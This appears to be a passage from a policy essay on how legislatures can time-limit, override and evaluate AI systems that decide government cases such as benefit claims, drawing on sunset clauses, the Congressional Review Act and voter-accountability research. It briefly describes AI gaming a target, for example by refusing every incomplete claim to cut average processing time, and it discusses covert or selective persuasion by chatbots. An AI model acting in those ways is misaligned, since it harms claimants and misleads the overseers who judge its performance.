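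Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal, and in May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, the House called off its vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. The law on business records went back to its narrower wording from before 2001, which covered only a few kinds of firms, such as hotels and car rental companies. Congress could let section 215 lapse partly because it knew this earlier wording would replace it. The FBI could still use the wider power in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

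Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a broader power, lets intelligence agencies require US providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to Americans. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. When that term ran out in April 2026, legislators extended it to 12 June instead of settling their disagreements.

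On 5 June the Senate failed to extend Section 702 further when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension before its members left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Part of the dispute had little to do with surveillance law. Democrats had opposed an extension ever since Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026).

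Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the authority lapsed, because a court approves the programme for a year at a time and the law allows collection until the current approval runs out. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, that the approval will run out on 17 March 2027. The agencies could therefore carry on as before for about nine months after the lapse.

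In November, senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. Some legislators wanted to do this before newly elected members took their seats, by adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026) notes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups that objected to the plan. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the law in the bill.

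Earlier renewals changed how the FBI used section 702. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal rules on who must approve a search of the collected data for Americans' communications. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The law cannot explain the whole fall because the FBI already had such rules, but the approaching renewal deadline may have given the FBI a reason to tighten its practice.

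### The Retained EU Law Bill

The UK proposed a much larger expiry and then abandoned it. When the country left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU-derived rules as domestic law to avoid sudden gaps in the law. In September 2022 the government introduced the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill, which would have ended most of these rules automatically on 31 December 2023 unless ministers kept or replaced them. The bill exempted Acts of Parliament, and it let ministers postpone the date for particular measures until 23 June 2026, ten years after the Brexit referendum.

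Nobody had a complete list of what would expire. The government's public catalogue held about 2,400 measures when the bill appeared, about 3,700 in January 2023 and about 4,800 by May. They covered paid holidays, food safety, chemicals and much else. Any measure that officials overlooked would expire without anyone having decided to repeal it. Going by the May figure, departments had to assess about 320 measures a month in the fifteen months between the bill's introduction and the deadline. Texas, by comparison, schedules an average of 22 agencies for review every two years. Reviewing an agency takes far longer than reviewing one regulation, but the Texas commission has had decades of practice and knows what is on its list.

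The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's cost estimates for new laws, rated the bill's impact assessment "not fit for purpose". The House of Commons still passed the bill in January 2023 with the deadline unchanged.

On 10 May, while the bill was in the House of Lords, Business and Trade Secretary Kemi Badenoch announced that the government would drop the general expiry. The bill would instead list about 600 measures to end on 31 December, and everything else would stay in force unless ministers changed it. She said departments had focused on preserving EU laws to avoid legal risk, when they should have been working on reform. The bill became law in June with 587 measures on the list, many of them already obsolete.

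The government had reversed the default and then restored it, because it could not let thousands of rules lapse with nothing to replace them and would have had to deal with the consequences itself. A parliament would be in the same position if it passed a law that set 31 December as the shutdown date for the AI system that pays pensions, but had no staff ready to take over. Everyone involved would expect an extension, and the supplier would have no reason to offer better terms. An expiry date is credible only if there is a fallback, an arrangement that takes over the work when the delegation ends.

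### Choosing the terms

A twelve-year term would be far too long for most AI delegations. If a supplier replaces its model every nine months, sixteen models would make decisions under a single vote, and legislators would have seen evidence about only one of them. Even a three-year term would cover four models.

Gersen points out that people tend to treat a law with a distant expiry date as if it were permanent. If the term is short, opponents can wait for it to end, so fewer of them will push for early repeal. But very short terms can make a trial misleading. Officials who expect an AI system to be gone in a year may not bother learning to use it well, and a supplier may put in extra effort until the renewal vote and relax afterwards.

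A rough model can help with the choice. Suppose each renewal costs R, and that the harm from problems nobody has dealt with since the last renewal grows steadily, by h a year for every year that passes. With a term of T years, the average annual cost is R/T + hT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2R/h)

If a renewal costs €3 million and h is €0.6 million, the best term is about 3.2 years. If models change faster and h doubles, the best term falls to about 2.2 years. Halving the term makes sense only if h quadruples. A legislature can therefore keep a fairly stable renewal cycle while models change quickly, as long as it has another way to respond to a new model between votes.

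One such way is to let events, as well as dates, trigger a review. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a democratic process that updates the rules on persuasion by AI every year or whenever a company is about to deploy a newly trained model. It also suggests that rules could bind only until a model passes a particular benchmark. These triggers would work for governments too, but the supplier should not control them, because it could avoid a review by describing a new model as a minor update, or train a model to pass the benchmark. The ministry should not control them either, since it may not want to draw attention to its own mistakes. A legislature could let a minority of its members, perhaps a quarter, demand a review. That minority could then force the ministry to produce evidence, but could not end the delegation by itself.

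The law also needs to specify what takes over when the delegation expires. The replacement can be an older set of rules, as with section 215, or another body, as with the Texas lottery. For benefit claims, it would probably be trained caseworkers. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, argues that they can go on affecting behaviour after they expire, even where nobody enforces them. People may likewise keep following an AI system that has lost its authority, so a ministry should cut off access to the system's scores on the expiry date.

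Staggering renewal dates keeps the work manageable. Texas has 134 bodies on its review schedule up to 2037, with between 10 and 34 due in each two-year round. A government with twelve AI delegations on three-year terms could consider four for renewal each year. It would avoid having to prepare twelve fallbacks at once, and reviewers could use what they learned from one system when assessing the next. But the legislature should be able to review several delegations together if they use the same model and it develops a serious fault.

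### Routine renewals and hold-outs

Legislators might renew a delegation without reviewing it. Gersen finds that Congress kept extending a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more pessimistic. She argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process.

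The argument from information is probably stronger for AI than for taxes. Once a system has decided claims for two years, its decisions provide evidence that did not exist when parliament first voted. But legislators need that evidence from someone other than the ministry and the supplier, which is a reason to have independent evaluators.

A legislature that delegates wisely will want to renew most of the time, so a high renewal rate does not prove that renewal is a formality. Better signs are whether members had the evidence before they voted, changed any terms, and voted on the delegation separately. Members would not get a separate vote on section 702, for example, if its renewal were added to a defence bill.

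Deadlines also give leverage to people who want something unrelated. In 2017, several Texas agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, would have expired without a sunset bill to extend them. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held the bill back to force a special session on other issues, such as which toilets transgender people could use. In that session, the legislature extended the agencies but did not pass the bill on toilets. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the related complaint that special interests can use sunset bills to expand government because these bills "must pass".

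A hold-out can extract at most roughly what a lapse would cost the other side. If a lapse would stop benefit payments and do €100 million of damage, the majority might give up almost that much to avoid it. If caseworkers can take over for €10 million, the majority has no reason to concede more than that. A good fallback therefore weakens hold-outs as well as making the expiry credible.

Opponents of a delegation will still have some leverage, because a sunset clause is meant to help those who want the delegation to end. This is a problem for anyone who supports time limits for the sake of equal control. If a third of one chamber can end a delegation that most citizens want to keep, the voters who elected that third have more control than everyone else. The law can reduce the problem by guaranteeing a vote on renewal, requiring only a simple majority to renew, and barring amendments on other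 subjects.

### A renewal calendar for a three-year delegation

Suppose a parliament lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2030. Parliament has to vote on renewal well before the end date, so that staff have time to take over if it votes no.

| Date | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | The delegation begins. The law names the model, the expiry date and the office that will take over. | The system may not decide claims. |
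| January 2029 | The ministry publishes its first-year results. Caseworkers decide all claims in one district for two weeks. | The ministry has three months to correct the problem and try again. |
| July 2029 | The ministry announces whether it will seek renewal, and on what terms. | Preparations for the handover begin. |
| January 2030 | The ministry publishes its second-year results and runs another trial with caseworkers. Independent evaluators start work. | The committee summons the minister. |
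| April 2030 | The evaluators publish their report. | Members may still vote, but only on a one-year renewal. |
| May 2030 | A committee hears claimants, caseworkers and the supplier. | The vote goes ahead on the evaluators' report. |
| By 30 June 2030 | Parliament holds a separate vote on renewal. | The delegation will end in December. |
| July to December 2030 | If parliament has not renewed the delegation, caseworkers take over another sixth of new claims each month. | Parliament may extend the delegation once, for 90 days. |
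| 31 December 2030 | The system's authority ends, and the ministry cuts off access to it. | Any later decision by the system is void. |

If 12,000 new claims arrive each month and each caseworker can decide 80 of them, the ministry needs 150 caseworkers by December, which means adding 25 a month from July. It cannot recruit and train that many people after losing a vote in June, so most of them must already work for the government and know the rules.

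If the supplier wants to change the model during the term, the new version should handle only a small share of claims, perhaps 5%, until the evaluators have compared its decisions with the old version's. The expiry date stays the same, since otherwise a supplier could postpone the vote indefinitely by releasing new models. In countries where defeated legislators keep their seats for some weeks after an election, the vote should not fall in that period.

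The supplier's contract should end on the same day as the delegation. If it runs longer, it needs a break clause, like the one in the NHS's data platform contract with Palantir, that lets the ministry leave on that date. Otherwise the ministry could end up paying for a system it no longer has the authority to use, which would give the finance ministry a reason to press for renewal.

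## Powers to overturn delegated rules that are rarely used

Between renewals, a legislature may want to cancel one rule without ending the whole delegation. Many legislatures have this power but rarely use it. Ministries may be avoiding rules that the legislature would cancel, or they may have stopped believing that it could cancel one. The difference matters because an unused power can keep citizens in control only if the legislature could really use it.

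### The United States after *Chadha*

From the 1930s, Congress attached a "legislative veto" to many of the powers it delegated, often letting a single chamber cancel an agency's decision. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service decided not to deport him because deportation would cause hardship. The House of Representatives reversed that decision and five others after a committee reviewed 340 cases. The Court held that such a reversal is a legislative act, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice White wrote in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 other statutory provisions.

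The Congressional Review Act of 1996 works within this limit. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, and for 60 working days the Senate can vote to cancel a rule by a simple majority, instead of the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. The House must also agree, and the president must sign the resolution unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

Congress has cancelled 43 rules this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026): one in 2001, 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021 and 23 in 2025–26. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists the dates in its *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*. All but two of the rules were cancelled in the first year of a new president from a different party than the last.

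This pattern arises largely because cancelling a rule normally requires the president's signature. The think tank American Action Forum (2025) notes that presidents are very unlikely to cancel their own administration's rules, so the power usually works only when a new president's party also controls both chambers. If a Congress ends before the 60 days are up, the new Congress gets a fresh period. In 2025 this allowed the new Congress to cancel rules that the Biden administration had issued since 16 August 2024.

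When government is divided, majorities in Congress can pass resolutions but not make them law. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 that presidents had successfully vetoed by December 2025, 11 of them under Joe Biden. The Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 will face the same obstacle. To override a veto by President Trump they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, by the count of Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

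Congress must also accept or reject a rule as a whole, because the Act prescribes the text of the resolution and forbids amendments. Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. In 2017 Congress cancelled a broad privacy rule from the Federal Communications Commission. Seven years later the commission issued a narrower rule on telling customers about data breaches, which one part of the old rule had covered. An appeals court panel allowed the new rule in 2025 (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). The majority compared the whole of each rule and found them different, while the dissenting judge compared only the parts about data breaches and found little more than technical changes.

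Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* that the full court will now reconsider the question. If the dissenting view prevails, legislators who object to one page of a long rule will have to accept a lasting ban on the rest too.

Deadlines have proved a weaker obstacle than party control. If an agency never submitted a document because it didn't consider it a rule, members of Congress can ask GAO whether it is one. If GAO decides that it is, a new period for cancelling it opens. Congress used this method in 2025 against plans for managing federal land. It also cancelled three waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the Act did not cover them. A federal judge has since ruled against the administration's attempt to bring the waivers under the Act,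 according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*.

In April 2026, Congress cancelled a ban on mining in part of a Minnesota forest, more than three years after the Biden administration imposed it. The Senate vote was 50 to 49, according to the bill tracker LegiList. Congress could therefore cancel a rule long after the usual deadline when the government was united, but not even a week-old rule when it was divided.

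### Britain, the European Union and Canada

British ministers issue much of the country's detailed law as statutory instruments. Most of these take effect unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them, usually within 40 days, and the House of Commons last did so in 1979, according to the UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*. Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, counted 17 rejections by either House among 170,000 instruments since 1950, or one in 10,000, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*.

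The government's control of the Commons makes annulment very difficult. A member can table a motion against an instrument, but the House sets aside no fixed time for these motions. A debate depends on the government granting time, unless an opposition party gives up one of its own days, according to the Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* (2022). If there is a vote, the government normally has a majority. Members cannot amend the instrument, and nothing short of rejection delays it much. The Study of Parliament Group's *Evidence on Delegated Legislation* (1996) already criticised all of this. A bill that would allow conditional amendments has shown no activity since July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*.

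The House of Lords, by contrast, may lose its power to block delegated rules if it uses it, because it is unelected. In 2015 it refused to approve cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The government abandoned the cuts but commissioned a review of the Lords' powers. One option in the *Strathclyde Review* (2015) was to remove the Lords from the procedure altogether. The Labour Party, then in opposition, did not support any later motion to block an instrument, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*.

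In the European Union, the Commission can adopt "delegated acts", which fill in or adjust the details of EU laws. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can stop an act by objecting before a deadline, usually two months, which can be extended. The law that delegates the power can also let either of them revoke it. They have objected to only a small number of the well over a thousand acts adopted.

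An objection in the European Parliament needs a majority of all members, so anyone who stays away in effect supports the Commission. In July 2022, 278 members voted to stop the Commission from classifying some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, but 353 votes were needed, and 328 members voted against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Neither body can amend an act, and both have far fewer specialists than the Commission. An objection that passes can lead the Commission to change its rules. In 2016 the Parliament rejected rules on information for small investors by 602 votes to 4, and the Commission rewrote them.

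Canada's federal cabinet can "disallow" a provincial law within a year of receiving it. This power shows how an override can stop being used, although the provinces are not strictly delegates, since they have their own constitutional authority. Federal governments disallowed 112 provincial laws, the last in 1943, when Alberta tried to stop Hutterites and "enemy aliens" from buying land. The cabinet doesn't need a vote in parliament, but disallowance is politically difficult because a province would treat it as an attack on its self-government, and people who object to a provincial law can usually go to court instead. In 1977 the federal government declined to disallow Quebec's French language charter, despite strong opposition to the charter. Four years later the Supreme Court observed that the power still existed in law but had in effect fallen into disuse.

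### Two explanations for disuse

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s, under which people with delegated authority consider how those above them would respond and avoid provoking them. If so, a legislature that never overrides its ministries may still have a great deal of control over them.

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert argues in *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014) that a constitutional provision can lose its binding force even though nobody repeals it. For this to happen, officials must have consciously left the provision unused for a long time and publicly repudiated it. Canada's disallowance power comes close to this description. The Commons' power to annul instruments probably does not, since members still table motions and would like to win them. It is better described as blocked, though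 the difference may not matter to a minister who wants to ignore Parliament.

A simple model shows why the number of overrides cannot settle which reading is right. Suppose a ministry would like a rule that is a distance d from what the legislature wants, and that the legislature overrides a rule only if it is more than k away, where k reflects the time, votes and political trouble that an override takes. A ministry that knows this chooses a rule at distance

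x = min(d, k)

If d is 10, the ministry gives up nine-tenths of what it wanted when k is 1 and nothing when k is 12. The legislature overrides nothing in either case, so one can only tell them apart by finding out how large k is or seeing whether rules change when k does.

American agencies do respond to changes in k, though not always as Friedrich's rule would suggest. A rule that an agency finishes in the last months of a presidency is much easier to cancel, so agencies try to finish early. According to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025), about 100 significant rules were at risk in 2025, probably fewer than in earlier changes of administration, in part because agencies had acted sooner. The threat clearly affected the agencies' timetable, but it may not have brought the rules any closer to what the next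 Congress wanted.

### Telling compliance from decay

Four kinds of evidence help to show whether an unused power still has any effect.

| Evidence | If ministries comply in anticipation | If the power has withered |
|---|---|---|
| Rules withdrawn under threat | Ministries withdraw or change rules in ways that meet the objection. | Ministries carry on as planned. |
| Near misses | Some attempts come close, and ministries adjust afterwards. | Nobody tries, or every attempt fails badly. |
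| Time from complaint to vote | A vote comes soon enough to limit the damage. | A vote takes years or never comes. |
| Staff assigned | Particular people read new rules and can draft an objection. | Nobody has this job. |

Some evidence of the first kind comes from the United States. In 1998 members of Congress introduced resolutions against a rule on home health care, and the responsible agency suspended it shortly afterwards. Balla, Dooling and Pérez report a trade association's view that the suspension "would have been much harder" to achieve without the resolutions. The association has reason to exaggerate the effect of a campaign it supported, but the researchers also cite studies of other cases in which agencies delayed, changed or withdrew rules under threat.

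Withdrawals are hard to interpret unless someone records the reason. UK Parliament records show that ministers withdrew a draft instrument in January 2026, but a withdrawal like this could be made to avoid a defeat or to correct a typing error. A legislature that wants to know whether its power to overturn rules works should make ministries publish their reasons for withdrawing them.

Balla and colleagues also found 211 resolutions of disapproval between 1996 and 2020, from both parties and not only after changes of government. Only 17 became law, although the total counts some rules twice because both chambers can introduce a resolution on the same rule. The 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed are stronger evidence that the power still matters, since each had a majority in both chambers. In the House of Lords, peers have tabled 16 motions to stop draft instruments that need Parliament's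 approval, according to the UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled (House of Lords)*, and the House has voted down nine motions of this kind. Peers more often use motions that only express regret and have no legal effect. The official list of these has 133 entries.

However, an attempt to overturn a rule is weak evidence that the power influences agencies if everyone expects the attempt to fail. In June 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse tried to use the Congressional Review Act against the Trump administration's repeal of a mercury rule, but the Senate upheld the repeal (Davidson, 2026, *Senate upholds Trump's mercury rule repeal*). Even if both chambers had passed his resolution, the president would almost certainly have vetoed it. Such an attempt can publicise an objection, but it gives an agency little reason to change a rule.

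The American example suggests that overturning a rule can take too long. Opponents of the Minnesota mining ban had to wait for a new president, and a rule can do a lot of harm in three years. In the House of Commons, a member who wants to overturn a rule may never get a vote on it.

Mistakes in basic record-keeping suggest that few people in a legislature read delegated rules, though the exact number is difficult to find out. Major rules in the United States must normally wait 60 days before they take effect, to give Congress time to review them. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies had published effective dates inconsistent with this wait for 119 of 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that agencies often do not know when the wait begins,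 because Congress does not consistently confirm that it has received a rule.

This evidence suggests that the American power is real but depends on who is president. The Commons' power is close to a formality while the government has a majority. The EU's power falls between the two.

### When AI decides thousands of cases

All these powers require a document to cancel, but an AI system can change how a ministry treats people without anyone writing a new rule. Suppose a system decides 12,000 housing benefit claims a month, 2,000 of them from people with irregular earnings. After an update, it refuses 14% of this group instead of 10%. That is 80 more refusals a month, each with a plausible explanation, though the regulations have not changed.

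The Congressional Review Act would probably not cover an update to an AI system. It excludes orders in individual cases, rules that apply only to particular parties, and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. A ministry could describe the update as an internal procedure and never report it. Legislators could argue that the update had changed people's rights, but they would first have to know about it.

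Overriding decisions one at a time would not work either. The committee in *Chadha* reviewed 340 cases and picked out six people. A committee doing the same for this benefits system would have to read about 35 times as many cases every month. It might also favour claimants with good connections, since members are most likely to hear about their cases.

Parliament's power would work better if it applied to whatever produces the pattern. Parliament could then cancel a model update, change a setting such as the score at which the system refuses a claim, or return one group of claims to caseworkers. In the example, it could send the 2,000 claims from people with irregular earnings to caseworkers and leave the other 10,000 with the system. Members who mostly approve of the system could support this because they would not have to accept or reject all of it.

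Delay matters more when a system decides quickly. The 60 working days that Congress had for reviewing rules at the end of 2024 spanned about four and a half months, in which this system would decide 54,000 claims. Under the American Act, a cancelled rule counts as never having taken effect. If the same applied to a model update, an override would put all 54,000 decisions in doubt, including the correct ones. Every month of delay would therefore raise k and give members another reason to leave the system alone. A more practical override would stop the faulty decisions immediately and reopen only the refusals in the affected group.

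A minority also needs a way to get a vote. In the United States, 30 of the 100 senators can force a resolution out of committee after 20 days. A parliament could copy this and suspend a disputed update until the vote, with the previous version handling claims in the meantime. The suspension should be short and allowed only once per update, or a minority could use it to block every improvement. The period for objecting should start only when the ministry has told parliament about an update, so that an unreported update stays open to challenge indefinitely. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that American agencies already have a similar reason to report more of their decisions.

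A ban on reissuing "substantially the same" rule is also hard to apply to software, because a supplier can retrain a model and get the same refusals from different code. An evaluator could run both versions on 10,000 old claims, including 300 refusals that parliament objected to. Suppose the new version repeats 285 of those refusals but decides 800 of the other claims differently. The two versions then match on about 92% of all claims and 95% of the disputed ones. The supplier could use the changed decisions to argue that the system is new, much as the appeals court's majority compared whole rules. For an override to be effective, the evaluator has to compare the decisions that parliament objected to.

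Friedrich's rule also works differently when the delegate is software. A civil servant who hears that a committee is angry may become more careful immediately, but a benefits model will usually go on deciding claims as before until the ministry or the supplier changes it. The ministry and the supplier therefore have to anticipate an override. They could respond by correcting the refusals that people complain about, or by releasing updates just before parliament goes on holiday. A legislature can find out which by comparing the dates of complaints with the dates of updates, and checking whether those refusals became less common.

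## Whether citizens can still judge how well the AI performs

A parliament can cancel a faulty model update only after someone notices the fault, and voters can punish a government for keeping a bad AI system only if they know it is bad. Few voters will read technical reports, and most judge governments by results, which political scientists call retrospective voting. Voters have always found this difficult, and parts of it become harder when AI makes the decisions.

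### What voters need

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (1999) says that one person is accountable to another if she is understood to have an obligation to act on the other's behalf, and the other can reward or punish her for how she does it. To use that power well, voters need to see outcomes, know whose decisions produced them and have something to compare them with. When a town's rubbish lies uncollected for three weeks, residents can see the bags, know that the council runs the lorries and can compare their streets with the next town's clean ones.

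Voters can use elections to sanction officials, by removing those who did badly so that others try harder, or to select them, by treating their records as evidence of how they will act in future. The threat of sanctions can't make an AI model try harder, though it may motivate the minister and the supplier. Selection looks more promising, because a model that decided claims well last month will probably decide similar claims well next month. But that record is evidence about only one version of the model, and the supplier may replace the model several times between elections.

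### How well voters judge results

The best-known pessimists about voters' judgement are the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels. Their paper *Blind Retrospection* (2004) reported that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks, an argument they developed in their book *Democracy for Realists* (2016). Their most famous case is New Jersey in the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people and holidaymakers deserted the coast. They estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points of the vote in the four counties that depended on beach tourism. If voters blame governments for bad luck, elections are a poor way to choose leaders or hold them accountable.

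Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They also compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without attacks, and in 32% of them found a gap at least as large as New Jersey's.

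Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never expected most shark attacks to affect elections. In 1916 the attacks ruined local businesses, and people explicitly blamed Wilson. They also pointed to their study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, which Fowler and Hall had not addressed. The New Jersey result is still weak evidence about voters in general, because it comes from one election in one state. Other scholars add that punishing a president after a disaster can be rational, because his response shows how competent he is. Voters could likewise forgive a minister for a power cut that stopped an AI system, but still punish the minister if nobody was ready to take over.

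Achen and Bartels found two historical cases in which people suffered but nobody explicitly blamed the government, and voters did not punish it. Similarly, if an AI system wrongly refuses 200 families a month, their hardship may not affect an election unless somebody shows that the system caused it.

### What changes when AI decides

Many outcomes become known too late to help citizens judge the AI currently in use. A family that loses its housing benefit may borrow for some months, fall behind on the rent and face eviction a year later. The eviction may not appear in official statistics until the following year, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model twice. The outcomes of human decisions are delayed too, but caseworkers and their habits change more slowly than software.

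Once an AI system decides every claim, citizens also lose the ability to compare it with human caseworkers. Suppose the share of wrong decisions in a year is q + s, where q depends on how well the system works and s on how difficult that year's claims are. Voters see only the total. If caseworkers decide a similar set of claims in the same year, their error rate is h + s, where h depends on how well they work. Subtracting their rate from the system's leaves q − h, which no longer includes the difficulty of the claims. For example, suppose a recession brings in more people with irregular earnings and the system's error rate rises from 10% to 13%. The system has got worse only if the error rate of caseworkers deciding similar claims rose by less than three points, and nobody can find that out if caseworkers no longer decide any claims. Figures from the last year in which people did the work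 do not help much, because they reflect that year's claims.

Software can also meet a target without serving its purpose. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) warn that governments have no established science for choosing which goal to optimise, and that data-driven systems give too much weight to what they can measure. Suppose caseworkers take 5 days over each of 800 complete claims and 30 days over each of 200 incomplete ones, because they track down the missing papers. The average is 10 days. A system that refuses the incomplete claims after one day, and counts each new application as a new claim, would cut the average to 4.2 days, but those 200 people would wait longer than before. Officials have long manipulated targets in this way, but a caseworker might object to doing so, while a system trained to reduce the average would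 refuse every incomplete claim.

### Who gets the blame

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether governments can escape blame by using AI. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,483 respondents in the Netherlands held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it.

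The two experiments differed in the kind of failure as well as the country, and Dutch respondents may have remembered the childcare benefits scandal that brought down their government in 2021. In the Dutch experiment, respondents also held a public body less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the body had built its own. This gives a minister a political reason to buy a system even if her own staff could build a better one. If the law named one minister as responsible for every decision, whoever supplied the software, voters would at least know whom to blame.

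### Learning about AI from AI

Citizens increasingly ask AI systems about public affairs, and may ask them how well the government's AI is doing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such conversations can change opinions, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points relative to people who had none. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When one experiment followed up with participants a month later, 36% to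 42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. About 81% of these claims were accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations can also change what people do.

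In these experiments, however, researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for four weeks and then divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

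Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The group also rated its chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

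This is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, but less so about an assistant on a government website, which citizens visit to ask about public services. A claimant who asks why the system refused her claim, and whether it treats people like her fairly, has started the kind of long, factual conversation in which AI is most persuasive. Albania's Diella already answers questions on the government's portal. If it also comes to score bids, a losing bidder could ask the same system whether the scoring was fair.

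Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. Every month, an audit office could use ordinary accounts to ask the government's assistant the same 500 questions about a benefits system and compare the answers with the published figures. It should also check for true but selective answers, such as a reply that mentions faster payments but leaves out a rise in wrongful refusals.

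### Trust without a track record

Public trust can change without any change in an AI system's performance, so governments may be wrong to treat trust as evidence that the system works. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* by having 1,198 people in Britain read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some descriptions had people doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. Reading about these benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also made respondents feel they had less control.

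Other respondents read the same benefits plus a paragraph on one risk of AI. Among those warned that the government might become dependent on AI and lose its own capacity, 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% when people did the work. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Citizens evidently care about being able to reverse a delegation, at least when someone draws their attention to it. But none of these respondents had seen a system's results, and a government could probably raise trust in a bad system by advertising its benefits.

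Personal experience does not seem to correct this. In a study of more than 1,500 workers by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, some received their tasks from a human manager and others from an algorithm. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), this experience had little effect on the workers' views of AI in government, while factual information changed them significantly. People may not connect their own experience with public policy, which makes published figures more important.

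Acceptance can also rise even when people do not get what they want. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who explored an interactive display of other people's experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, considered the process more legitimate. This is valuable if the decision was reasonable, but the display might also make people less likely to challenge a mistake.

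### Judging results without understanding methods

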